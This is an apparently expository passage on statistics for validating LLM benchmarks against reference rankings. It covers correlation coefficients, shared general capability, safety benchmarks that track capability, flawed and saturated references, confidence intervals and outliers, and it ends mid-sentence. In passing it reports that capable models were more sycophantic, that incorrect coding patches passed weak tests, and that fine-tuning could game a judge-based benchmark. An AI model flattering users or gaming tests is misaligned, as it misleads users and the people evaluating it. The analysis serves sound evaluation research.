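In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied this practice, which they call benchmark agreement testing, using over 40 benchmarks and more than 200 models. Their results end in January 2024, so the individual coefficients are out of date, but developers still face the same choices.

One of their examples is AlpacaEval 2, which uses GPT-4 to judge models' answers to users' instructions. Over 20 randomly chosen models, it had a Kendall's τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions that an LLM judge grades. If there are no ties, this means AlpacaEval 2 ordered 91% of model pairs the same way as Chatbot Arena and 79% the same way as MT-Bench. Both references are meant to show how well a model serves its users, so a developer could have justified choosing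 either one.

The Open LLM Leaderboard, which averages several academic tests, had a τ of 0.36 with Chatbot Arena and 0.81 with MMLU. The second figure partly reflects overlap, because MMLU is one of the tests in the average. It's worth checking whether two benchmarks share questions before trusting their correlation.

The choice of models matters about as much. Perlitz and colleagues found that τ between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99, depending on how many models they included. Agreement was also lower among models adjacent in rank than among models drawn from the whole range, and the gap widened as the sets got smaller. Sampling error and the narrower range of quality both contribute. The top three models were almost never the same across benchmarks, which is a problem for the many readers who consult a benchmark to find the best model.

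Finally, the same data look better with one coefficient than with another. Across all pairs of benchmarks, Perlitz and colleagues fitted the line

$$r \approx 0.86\,\tau + 0.21$$

Researchers have nevertheless used fixed thresholds without adjusting for this. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2021) required 0.8 for both score and rank correlations, while Sun and colleagues (2023) required a rank correlation of 0.7. On the fitted line, a Pearson's $r$ of 0.8 corresponds to a τ of about 0.69, so a benchmark could meet Liu and colleagues' threshold for scores but miss it for ranks.

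### What the remedies fix, and what they assume

Perlitz and colleagues recommend four changes:

- Combine all the suitable references into one. For each benchmark, compute the share of other models that each model beats, then average these win rates across benchmarks.
- Use at least ten models and draw them at random from the full range of sizes, architectures and training methods.
- Report the coefficient at several granularities, for example for groups of 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.
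- Instead of a fixed pass mark, compare the coefficient with those that other benchmarks reach against the same reference.

They tested the aggregate reference, the choice of models and the choice of metric by repeating the comparison under many set-ups. With the usual arbitrary choices, the coefficients had a standard deviation of 0.31, so one developer could honestly report 0.5 and another 0.8 for the same benchmark. Each of the three changes alone reduced this to between 0.20 and 0.23, and all three together reduced it to 0.10. The Python package BenchBench carries out the procedure, and its leaderboard ranks benchmarks by agreement with the aggregate.

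This is a large improvement in consistency, but it isn't evidence that the answers are right, since a procedure that always returned 0.9 would have a standard deviation of zero.

The relative pass mark needs the most care. Let $a$ be the new benchmark's agreement with the reference, and let $\bar a$ and $s$ be the mean and standard deviation of the existing benchmarks' agreement with it. The new benchmark passes if

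$$z = \frac{a-\bar a}{s} > -1$$

If the existing coefficients are roughly normally distributed, about 84% of existing benchmarks pass by construction, so a new benchmark only needs a higher coefficient than the bottom sixth. This is reasonable if most existing benchmarks measure the right thing, but the calculation can't show that they do.

Oddly, the pass mark is also lower in fields with less agreement about what is being measured. If existing benchmarks agree with the reference at 0.75 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a new one needs 0.70. If they agree at only 0.50, with a standard deviation of 0.20, it needs 0.30. In a very uniform field, a benchmark that corrected a mistake common to all the others might fail. Because the method rewards agreement, the benchmark at the top of the BenchBench leaderboard is the most typical one, not necessarily the best.

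A relative pass mark is still better than an arbitrary threshold of 0.8 because it accounts for the models, the coefficient and the reference benchmark. But authors who use one should list the benchmarks in the comparison and explain why they trust them.

### Why unrelated benchmarks agree

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated Spearman's ρ between pairs of benchmarks in its own database, keeping only benchmarks that shared at least five models with every other. The median was 0.73. For benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, it was 0.79, and for benchmarks in different categories it was 0.68. (One paragraph of the group's explanation swaps the last two figures, but the rest of the text fits this order.)

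So a correlation of 0.7 between a new mathematics test and an older one is roughly what a coding test would achieve. Epoch AI warns that the figures rest on few models and that benchmarks covering a long span of release dates tend to show higher correlations. Both problems affect the exact values but don't change the comparison much.

Spearman found the same pattern in people in 1904, when he observed that scores on very different mental tests were all positively correlated. He proposed that one variable, general intelligence or *g*, explained these correlations. Researchers have since applied the same statistics to LLMs, usually by finding the single weighted combination of benchmarks that accounts for the most variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in ten benchmarks across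 156 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews an earlier analysis that put the share at 65.6%. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) found a share of 90% using five benchmarks and 19 models. In humans, the figure is typically 40% to 60%.

A common factor of this size can produce high correlations between tests that have nothing else in common. Suppose that $G$ is a model's general capability and that the scores on two tests, $X$ and $Y$, each combine $G$ with something specific to that test. With every variable scaled to a variance of 1,

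$$X = \lambda_X G + \sqrt{1-\lambda_X^2}\;S_X \qquad\qquad Y = \lambda_Y G + \sqrt{1-\lambda_Y^2}\;S_Y$$

where $\lambda_X$ and $\lambda_Y$ are the tests' correlations with general capability. If $S_X$ and $S_Y$ are unrelated to each other and to $G$, the only thing the two tests share is $G$, and their correlation is

$$r_{XY} = \lambda_X\lambda_Y$$

If $X$ is a history quiz, $Y$ is a test of bug fixing, and each correlates at 0.85 with general capability, they correlate with each other at $0.85 \times 0.85$, or about 0.72, which is very close to Epoch AI's median. Perlitz and colleagues also warn that strong models doing well on many tasks is different from two benchmarks measuring the same qualities.

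An aggregate reference makes this worse for anyone who wants evidence about a specific ability. Averaging several benchmarks tends to cancel what is specific to each and leave what they share. The average of five tests like those above would correlate at 0.96 with $G$. A sixth test on any subject that also correlates at 0.85 with $G$ would correlate at 0.82 with that average, compared with 0.72 with any one of the five. The aggregate is a steadier reference, but it mostly measures general capability unless all its benchmarks test the same narrow ability.

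### Taking general capability out

Partial correlation is a simple way to ask whether two tests share anything beyond the common factor. It is the correlation between what remains of each score after subtracting the part that general capability predicts:

$$r_{XY\cdot G} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{XG}\,r_{YG}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XG}^2)(1-r_{YG}^2)}}$$

Suppose a new test of legal reasoning correlates at 0.80 with an established law exam, and each correlates at 0.85 with a general index. The partial correlation between the two law tests, controlling for the index, is $(0.80 - 0.85^2)/(1 - 0.85^2) = 0.0775/0.2775$, or about 0.28. The tests share something specific, but much less than 0.80 would suggest. If they had correlated at 0.72, the partial correlation would be about zero, and the developer would have no evidence that the new test measures anything specific to law.

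The same calculation gives a rough estimate of how much benchmarks in the same Epoch AI category share beyond the common factor. If the common factor accounts for all of the 0.68 correlation across categories, benchmarks in the same category have a partial correlation of about $(0.79-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or 0.34. The estimate is rough because it treats medians of rank correlations as if they came from a single pair of tests.

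A partial correlation is easy to get wrong. The general index has to leave out both of the tests being compared, or it will subtract part of what is being studied. The index must also be accurate. If it correlates at only 0.95 with true general capability, two tests that share nothing specific will still show a partial correlation of about 0.20, because controlling for the index does not remove all of the general capability they share. The estimate is also imprecise. With 20 models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of 0.28 runs from about −0.2 to 0.65.

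Few validations include enough models to give a firm answer, but authors could at least report how the new benchmark correlates with an unrelated test as well as with the intended reference.

### AlignEval: ranking models without scoring their answers

*On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) introduces AlignEval, a benchmark that ranks models by estimating how much people will like their answers, without examining the answers.

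The benchmark uses a fixed set of 2,671 questions. Each contains a user's instruction, two answers written by other models, and a strong LLM's verdict on which answer is better (GPT-4o in one version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in another). The model under test picks the better answer, and its score is its chance-corrected agreement with the verdicts. To build the set, Liu and colleagues showed GPT-4o every pair in both orders and discarded the pairs for which its verdict depended on the order, which removed about half of them. In an earlier experiment with 15 models, this filtering raised the correlation between how well models judged answers and how well they wrote them from 0.79 to 0.97.

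Liu and colleagues then compared AlignEval with Chatbot Arena's April 2025 style-controlled ranking of 23 models. Some of their results are below, along with the effect of averaging each benchmark's ranks with those from IFEval, which uses a program to check whether a model followed precise instructions.

| Benchmark | ρ with Chatbot Arena | ρ after averaging with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| AlignEval (GPT-4o's verdicts) | 0.856 | 0.946 |
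| AlignEval (Claude's verdicts) | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 0.746 | 0.925 |
| MixEval | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| IFEval alone | 0.919 | – |

The combination produced the headline result of 0.94. IFEval alone reached 0.919, higher than either version of AlignEval, even though IFEval was designed to test compliance with formatting instructions. Adding IFEval also raised every other benchmark in the table to at least 0.900.

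The common factor probably explains much of this, since better models tend to judge answers, follow formatting rules and please users better. Liu and colleagues published each model's scores, so it is possible to see how much of AlignEval's agreement a more conventional test can account for. MixEval, which poses existing benchmark questions that resemble real users' queries, correlates at 0.816 with Chatbot Arena and at about 0.80 with the GPT-4o version of AlignEval. This gives a partial correlation of

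$$\frac{0.856-0.80\times0.816}{\sqrt{(1-0.80^2)(1-0.816^2)}} \approx 0.59$$

between AlignEval and Chatbot Arena. So AlignEval does seem to pick up something about human preference that MixEval misses. However, MixEval alone is a poor measure of general capability, and with MixEval and IFEval together as the control, the figure falls to about 0.4. With 23 models, the 95% interval around that figure runs from about −0.04 to 0.7, so the remaining link could be chance.

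AlignEval can still be useful to a developer who wants a cheap estimate of how an ordinary new model would rank, and who may not care why it works. But the estimate depends on models' judging and writing abilities continuing to improve together, and Liu and colleagues point out that fine-tuning a model to act as a judge could raise its AlignEval rank without improving its answers much. There are already small signs of favouritism. The version with GPT-4o's verdicts ranked an earlier GPT-4o second, while the version with Claude's verdicts ranked Claude 3.5 Sonnet first.

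The low figure for AlpacaEval contrasts with the 0.98 correlation that its length-controlled version had with Chatbot Arena in 2024. Liu and colleagues found lower correlations for all the benchmarks than their developers had reported at release, and suggest that the stronger models in their sample were harder to rank. They also used a different reference, the style-controlled ranking. A published correlation can be out of date within a year even if the benchmark doesn't change.

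### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A high correlation with general capability is a problem for some benchmarks, such as those meant to measure safety. A company that trains a larger model and sees its score on a "safety" test rise may announce progress on safety, even though the score would have risen without any safety work. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examines how often benchmarks allow this.

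They collected scores for 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and used the first principal component (the weighted combination along which the models differ most) as each model's capability score. This component captured 70.8% of the variance. They reversed some safety benchmarks' scores so that higher always meant safer, then computed Spearman's ρ between the capability score and each safety benchmark.

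| Benchmark | What it tests | ρ with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | questions on long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Chatbot Arena | users' preferences | 0.62 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 |
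| CrowS-Pairs | avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | avoiding biased guesses | −0.37 |
| MACHIAVELLI | avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |

The ordinary capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, and by that standard QuALITY, ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look like capability benchmarks too. Ren and colleagues also found that they could not reliably tell in advance which tests would correlate strongly with capability. For two tests of "ethics", the correlations were 0.82 and −0.50, perhaps because the first measures what a model knows about morality and the second measures how it acts. Ren and colleagues recommend that developers of safety benchmarks always report the correlation with capability.

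That is good advice, and it amounts to a check for discriminant validity. As Ren and colleagues themselves say, a low coefficient does not show that a benchmark is good. A negative coefficient does not show that a benchmark is independent of capability either, so it would be wrong to count the sycophancy test as uncorrelated. At −0.67, it was tied to capability about as closely as ordinary benchmarks were to each other, but in the opposite direction, because the more capable models of 2024 were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear.

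A correlation across models is also of limited use for judging a particular intervention. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a model's stated probabilities. It correlated at 0.955 with accuracy across chat models, so ranking models by Brier score is nearly the same as ranking them by accuracy. But if researchers try two methods of improving one model's probabilities, and its accuracy stays the same, the Brier score may isolate the improvement quite well. Similarly, a technique that raised a model's TruthfulQA score without changing its capability would be real progress on whatever TruthfulQA measures. The high correlation between TruthfulQA and capability is a reason to require a comparison at equal capability before accepting a claim about safety.

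### When the common factor is the target

One response is that general capability is worth measuring. If most benchmarks largely agree, a single number can summarise them, and many people want that number. Epoch AI cites the agreement between benchmarks as the reason for its *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one scale for comparing models over time. In psychology, too, *g* predicts school results and job performance fairly well, whatever its cause.

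A high correlation with a broad index is direct evidence for the claim "my cheap test tracks general capability", but it doesn't help a developer who claims "my test measures legal reasoning". A developer making the first claim should also keep the new test out of the index. Epoch AI's benchmarks have a median correlation of 0.90 with its own index, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96, but some of that agreement is automatic because each benchmark is part of the index.

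Even the first claim depends on why benchmarks agree and whether they will continue to. Krakauer distinguishes *g* as a statistical summary from *g* as a single underlying ability, and the data on LLMs support the statistical summary much better than the underlying ability. Models might do well on many tests because they share an architecture and training method, because they learned from much the same text, or because newer models are better at everything. An old objection to Spearman also applies. If each test draws on a different but overlapping mixture of many small skills, all the tests will correlate even if no general ability exists.

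If the agreement comes from developers improving everything at once, it could weaken once they start to specialise. Krakauer reports signs of this on four benchmarks, where the first component explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models trained for long chains of reasoning. As Krakauer acknowledges, four models are far too few to establish a trend. With four models, the first component also has to explain at least a third of the variance whatever the scores are. Still, the possibility is a reason to recheck a general index on recent models, and to be suspicious of a cheap substitute that nobody has rechecked.

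### When the reference is wrong

Unlike the reference benchmarks discussed so far, some score answers incorrectly. The best-known case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. An AI agent writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so a wrong patch can also pass. In one problem, the correct patch has to convert a database password to text before using it. The tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed.

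In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. First, an LLM wrote additional tests for code that the correct patch affects but the existing tests never run. Then an LLM wrote deliberately faulty patches that still passed, and the researchers generated new tests to catch them. They also inspected all 500 problems by hand and corrected the 53 whose new tests were too closely tied to the official solution.

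The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents that had passed before, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Spearman's ρ between the old and new rankings was 0.82. (An appendix gives 0.79, but the published ranks fit the higher figure.)

If a new benchmark ranked these 30 agents exactly as the strengthened tests do, its correlation with the official leaderboard would be only 0.82, which its developers might see as a weakness. A rival benchmark with the same gaps in its tests as the official one could easily score higher. Spearman's formula can correct for random noise in human votes, but these errors are systematic and a new benchmark can share them, so a higher correlation may come from a worse benchmark.

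The damage done by a flawed reference depends on which models are compared. The 30 agents originally scored between 70.4% and 78.8%, so modest corrections were enough to reorder them. Yu and colleagues also rescored 29 models that all used the same simple set-up, with original scores from 8% to 74%. The published ranks of these models before and after rescoring give a ρ of about 0.99. A developer who validated a coding benchmark on those 29 models would see no sign of the problem.

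Mathematics benchmarks can have faulty answer keys too. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. An update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). In Tier 4, the hardest set, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 12 corrected problems and 7 removed ones. Anyone who cites a correlation with FrontierMath should therefore state the version, and correlations calculated before the update are worth recomputing.

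### When the reference runs out

A reference benchmark can't distinguish the leading models if they all answer its questions correctly. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports that the model solved the last problem in the set that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

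Tier 4 has 43 problems left after the June update, so a score of 98% means missing one. A model that missed two would score 95%. The sampling error at this level is about two percentage points, so the order of the two models could easily reverse on a fresh set of equally hard problems. Reliability falls because the differences between the best models' true scores on Tier 4 have shrunk towards zero while the error remains. A new benchmark that separated these models perfectly could still correlate poorly with Tier 4.

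A saturated benchmark will still produce high correlation coefficients if the sample includes older, weaker models, because their scores are still spread out. Such a coefficient is accurate for the whole sample, but it doesn't show whether the two benchmarks agree on current models. Before choosing a reference, a developer should check how widely its scores vary among the models the new benchmark is meant to rank, and reject it if most of those scores are within a few points of the maximum.

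A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) contains 68 problems that were still open in August 2026, which a model must prove or disprove in a form that a computer can check. It gave five models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the other four scored 0%. Six of the ten pairs of models are therefore tied, and GPT-6 Astra leads in the other four. Any other mathematics test that ranked GPT-6 Astra first would agree with every ordering in this reference.

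## Choosing which models to compare, and how many

BLEU has barely changed since 2002, yet its correlation with human ratings has varied from year to year. *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) cites a review of BLEU's results from 2006 to 2016 at WMT, an annual machine translation conference whose organisers compare metrics with human ratings. The correlations for translation between English and German were low in most years up to 2012, possibly because some strong entries were rule-based programs, which tended to get low BLEU scores even when people rated them well. Few teams still submitted such programs by 2016, and most metrics correlate highly with human ratings of the later neural systems.

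The correlation coefficient depends on the models compared as well as on the evaluation. A small set of models gives an imprecise coefficient, a set of similar models tends to give a low one, and a single very weak model can produce a high one even if the evaluation can't rank the others.

### The Fisher interval

If a developer tests 20 models and finds a Pearson's $r$ of 0.90, another 20 models of the same sort would give a slightly different value. The standard error of $r$ is roughly $(1-r_{\text{true}}^2)/\sqrt n$, which depends on the unknown true correlation, and the errors are lopsided because $r$ can't exceed 1.

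The statistician Ronald Fisher solved both problems by converting $r$ into a quantity $z=f(r)$ whose standard error is nearly the same whatever the true correlation. A small change in $r$ changes $z$ by $f'(r)$ times as much, so the standard error of $z$ is about $f'(r_{\text{true}})(1-r_{\text{true}}^2)/\sqrt n$. This is constant if $f'(r)=1/(1-r^2)$, and integrating gives

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}=\operatorname{artanh}(r)$$

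A more exact calculation replaces $\sqrt n$ with $\sqrt{n-3}$. The 95% interval for the correlation is then

$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r)\pm\frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

For $r=0.90$ and 20 models, $z$ is 1.472 and its standard error is 0.243. The interval for $z$ runs from 0.997 to 1.948, which converts back to an interval for $r$ from 0.76 to 0.96.

| Models | Interval if $r=0.90$ | Interval if $r=0.70$ |
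|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.09 to 0.99 | −0.48 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.62 to 0.98 | 0.13 to 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 0.96 | 0.37 to 0.87 |
| 40 | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.85 to 0.93 | 0.58 to 0.79 |

In *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics*, Wei (2019) asks for at least five systems because that is the smallest number that can show that a correlation differs from zero. This is a very weak requirement, as the first row of the table shows.

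The standard error of $z$ is slightly different for rank correlations. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives it as $\sqrt{(1+\rho^2/2)/(n-3)}$ for Spearman's $\rho$ and $\sqrt{0.437/(n-4)}$ for Kendall's $\tau$. A $\rho$ of 0.90 on 20 models has an interval of 0.72 to 0.97, a little wider than the interval for $r$.

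*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) is unusual in justifying its sample size. It uses fifteen models, more than the minimum of ten that Perlitz and colleagues recommended, and gives a standard error of about 0.27 for a true correlation near zero. The paper describes this as enough to "distinguish strong agreement from little or no agreement". It is, but fifteen models are too few to reliably distinguish strong from moderate agreement, since a $\rho$ of 0.85 would have an interval of 0.53 to 0.96.

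Published coefficients often look much less informative once someone adds the interval. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) did this for correlations between public and hidden rankings of AI agents. A $\rho$ of −0.13 with $n=13$ had an interval of −0.64 to 0.45, and a $\rho$ of 0.69 with $n=20$ had an interval of 0.35 to 0.87. (These come from the formula for Pearson's $r$, so they are slightly too narrow.)

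### Resampling models or resampling questions

Fisher's formula assumes that the scores follow a normal distribution, but the bootstrap does not. The developer draws $n$ models at random from the original $n$, with replacement, so some models may appear more than once and others not at all. The developer recomputes the coefficient for each of several thousand such draws and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

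*HAKARI-Bench* (2026), a collection of shortened tests for document-search models, used this method to compare three of its tests with the full-size originals, on 18 to 24 models each. The lower limits for $\rho$ were between 0.88 and 0.92. Such high values are unsurprising because each test is a short version of the benchmark it was compared with.

One can also resample the questions while keeping the models fixed, or resample both. Deutsch and colleagues compared these options on three sets of human-rated summaries. They split the systems and source texts into halves, computed an interval for a metric's correlation coefficient from one half, and checked whether it contained the coefficient from the other half. Over 1,000 splits of each set, the interval contained that coefficient 58% to 70% of the time when they resampled only the texts, 76% to 81% when they resampled only the systems,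 and 82% to 98% when they resampled both. Intervals from Fisher's formula contained it 72% to 87% of the time.

Deutsch and colleagues conclude that resampling both is best because its coverage came closest to 95%. That target makes sense for predicting the coefficient on the next set of models, but it is too strict for an ordinary confidence interval. The coefficient from the second half also has sampling error, so an accurate 95% interval for the true correlation would contain it only about 83% of the time. Measured against 83%, Fisher's formula did well on two of the three sets.

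The low figures for resampling only the texts matter more in practice, because it is easy to compute an interval this way and leave out the choice of models. *RehearsalBench* (2026) tests whether models can predict the effects of changes in a company. Its ranking of 12 models correlated with their ranking on real changes at $\rho$ = 0.92, with a bootstrap interval of 0.50 to 0.92. The paper resampled the real changes but kept the same 12 models, so the interval covers only the uncertainty in those models' scores on the real changes. It extends as low as 0.50 partly because the models ranked fourth to eighth had nearly equal scores and easily changed places. The Fisher interval, which accounts for the choice of models, runs from 0.67 to 0.98.

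### Is 0.93 better than 0.90?

Suppose benchmark A has an $r$ of 0.93 with human ratings and benchmark B has 0.90, both on the same 20 models. The Fisher intervals, 0.83 to 0.97 and 0.76 to 0.96, overlap heavily, but that alone doesn't show whether the difference is due to chance. Both coefficients use the same models and ratings, so an unlucky choice of models would probably lower both, and the difference between them can be more certain than either value.

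Graham and Baldwin (2014), in *Testing for Significance of Increased Correlation with Human Judgment*, recommend a test from 1959, the Williams test, which takes this into account. Let 1 be benchmark A, 2 be benchmark B and 3 be the human ratings. Then

$$t=\frac{(r_{13}-r_{23})\sqrt{(n-1)(1+r_{12})}}{\sqrt{2K\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{13}+r_{23})^2}{4}(1-r_{12})^3}}$$

$$K=1-r_{12}^2-r_{13}^2-r_{23}^2+2r_{12}r_{13}r_{23}$$

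and one compares $t$ with a $t$ distribution with $n-3$ degrees of freedom. The result depends on $r_{12}$, the correlation between the two benchmarks, which papers rarely report.

If A and B correlate at 0.90 with each other, $t$ is 0.81 and the one-sided p-value is about 0.21. Even if they correlate at 0.98, $t$ is only 1.70, just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level. With a correlation of 0.90, the developer would need about 75 models for a difference of 0.03 to be significant. So 20 models are normally too few to show that A is better than B.

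Graham and Baldwin applied the test to the metrics in a 2012 WMT competition. On a given language pair, only 34% of the metrics were significantly better than BLEU, and no metric was significantly better on all seven pairs.

The paired bootstrap is an alternative that doesn't assume normal scores. It computes both coefficients for each random draw of models and records the difference. If the middle 95% of the differences includes zero, the data don't show which benchmark agrees better with the human ratings.

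Neither method is good at detecting small differences. Deutsch and colleagues tested them by comparing ROUGE-1 with a damaged version that counted only a random share of each summary's words. At the system level, both methods almost never detected that the intact metric was better. A permutation test did better. It standardises the two metrics' scores, swaps them at random many times, and counts how often the swaps produce a difference as large as the real one. The version Deutsch and colleagues prefer swaps scores for individual outputs, so it works for two LLM judges that graded the same answers but not for two benchmarks with different questions. With two such benchmarks, one can swap each model's whole set of scores between them.

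The Williams test has more power when correlations are high. In the 2019 WMT results for German–English, where correlations averaged about 0.9, 81 of 231 pairs of metrics differed significantly. When Deutsch and colleagues shifted the correlations to an average of 0.6, only 3 pairs did. A non-significant result is therefore weak evidence that two evaluations are equally good.

### Why four models from one family count for less than four

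These calculations treat each model as an independent observation, but models from one developer often share training data and methods. If the shared data help on the new benchmark but not on the reference, all of that developer's models will score higher on the new benchmark than their reference scores predict.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), models predicted how 30 business ventures would rank by money raised, and the rankings from different versions of GPT-5 correlated with one another at 0.80 to 0.97. However, Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash produced very different rankings, so models that share a name aren't always similar.

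A rough calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose there are $n$ models in families of $m$, and the scores of two models from the same family correlate at $a$ on both evaluations. For estimating a correlation, the set is then worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{n}{1+(m-1)a^2}$$

independent models. Twenty models in five families of four, with $a=0.7$, are worth about eight. The interval around an $r$ of 0.90 is then 0.53 to 0.98 instead of 0.76 to 0.96.

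Linguists have the same problem, since related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. *Computational Typology* (2025) describes models that split each language's value into a family part and a language part, and estimate a correlation for each. In one example, two grammatical features were clearly correlated across families, but the data couldn't show whether they were also correlated within families.

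A benchmark developer can do something similar by correlating the family averages and separately checking whether the benchmark orders the members of each family correctly. If the members differ mainly in size, the second check is easy to pass, because larger models do better on most tests. A bootstrap should draw whole families instead of single models, although with only five or six families the confidence interval will be unreliable.

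### Why agreement falls among similar models

Adding more models makes the coefficient more precise, but it will be precise about the wrong thing if the models differ more widely than those that users will compare. Suppose the new score $y$ depends on the reference score $x$ in a straight line, with a random error of constant size:

$$y=\alpha+\beta x+e$$

If the reference scores have a standard deviation of $S$ and the errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the squared correlation is

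$$R^2=\frac{\beta^2S^2}{\beta^2S^2+\sigma^2}$$

Now keep only a group of similar models, whose reference scores have a smaller standard deviation $s$. The slope and the errors stay the same, but the differences between models shrink. Replacing $S$ with $s$ and eliminating $\beta$ and $\sigma$ gives the correlation in the narrower group:

$$r=\frac{uR}{\sqrt{1-R^2+u^2R^2}},\qquad u=\frac{s}{S}$$

This effect is called range restriction. Psychologists usually apply the formula in reverse, to estimate the correlation in a whole population from a selected group. R Documentation's *rangeCorrection* gives that version as Thorndike Case 2.

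| Spread of quality compared with the original set | Correlation |
|---|---|
| the same | 0.95 |
| a half | 0.84 |
| a quarter | 0.61 |
| a tenth | 0.29 |

For example, suppose a benchmark correlates at 0.95 with Chatbot Arena on models whose Arena scores have a standard deviation of 50 points. The benchmark's typical error is then equivalent to about 16 Arena points. An error that size matters little when models are 50 or 100 points apart. But Arena's top ten models in September 2026 were within about 15 points of one another, with a standard deviation of roughly 5. The expected correlation among those ten is 0.29.

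A low correlation among the best models therefore doesn't show that a benchmark works worse for them. Universities face the same issue when they check an admissions test using only the students they admitted. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge a test by how well it ranks people within the selected group.

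Benchmark developers tend to validate on models of very different quality, but other people then use the benchmark to choose between close competitors. *Direct Selection*, a guide to correcting for such mismatches, uses the term "range enhancement" for a study sample that is more varied than the target population. The correlation across the wide set may be correct, but it shows how well the benchmark separates models of very different quality, which is easier than ranking similar ones.

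The formula assumes a linear relation and constant error, and both assumptions can fail for LLMs. The relation isn't linear if the new benchmark is close to saturation, because the best models' scores bunch together near the maximum and the correlation falls further than predicted. The error isn't constant if, for instance, weak models score close to chance on a benchmark of very hard questions that separates strong models well. In that case the correlation might fall less than predicted, or not at all.

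According to *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions*, corrected correlations are usually less biased than uncorrected ones even when the assumptions don't hold. But Le and Schmidt (2006) point out that this version of the formula is only appropriate when selection depends solely on $x$, which is rare. People who pick models by price or release date are selecting on something else. The formula is useful for planning a validation and for spotting an implausible claim, but it is no replacement for testing the models of interest. (Delta correlation, which counts only pairs of models with close scores, is one way to do that.)

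### Outliers in the 2019 translation results

A single extreme model can have an even larger effect. Suppose 20 models have similar quality and the new evaluation ranks them at random, so that $r$ is zero. If we add one model that both the evaluation and the reference place 10 standard deviations below the mean of the rest, the correlation for the 21 models is 0.83, even though the evaluation can only distinguish that one model from the others.

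Mathur and colleagues found real cases like this in the WMT data from 2019. Two of the 22 English–German systems were much worse than the others. YiSi-2, a metric that compares a translation with the original sentence instead of with a human translation, had an $r$ of 0.92 with human ratings when those two systems were included and −0.01 when they were removed.

| Translation | Metric | Systems, before and after | $r$, all systems | $r$, without outliers |
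|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | YiSi-2 | 22, 20 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| English–German | BLEU | 22, 20 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| English–German | YiSi-1 | 22, 20 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| English–Kazakh | BLEU | 11, 9 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Lithuanian–English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Gujarati–English | BLEU | 11, 10 | 0.83 | 0.97 |

The outliers also hid differences between metrics. With all 22 English–German systems, BLEU looked almost as good as YiSi-1, which compares the meaning of phrases, but the gap was much wider without the outliers. In the Gujarati–English data, BLEU's correlation rose when Mathur and colleagues removed the outlier, because many metrics had scored that system too high. They advise against reporting only the coefficient without outliers, because that would hide such failures.

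A confidence interval from Fisher's formula doesn't show how much a correlation depends on outliers. For BLEU on all 22 English–German systems, the interval is 0.93 to 0.99, but the correlation is only 0.81 without the two outliers. A bootstrap over systems is more likely to reveal this dependence, because about one resample in eight leaves out both outliers.

To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues use only the human scores $s_i$. A system on which the metric and the raters disagree may look odd on a graph, but it is evidence about the metric and should stay in. They compute

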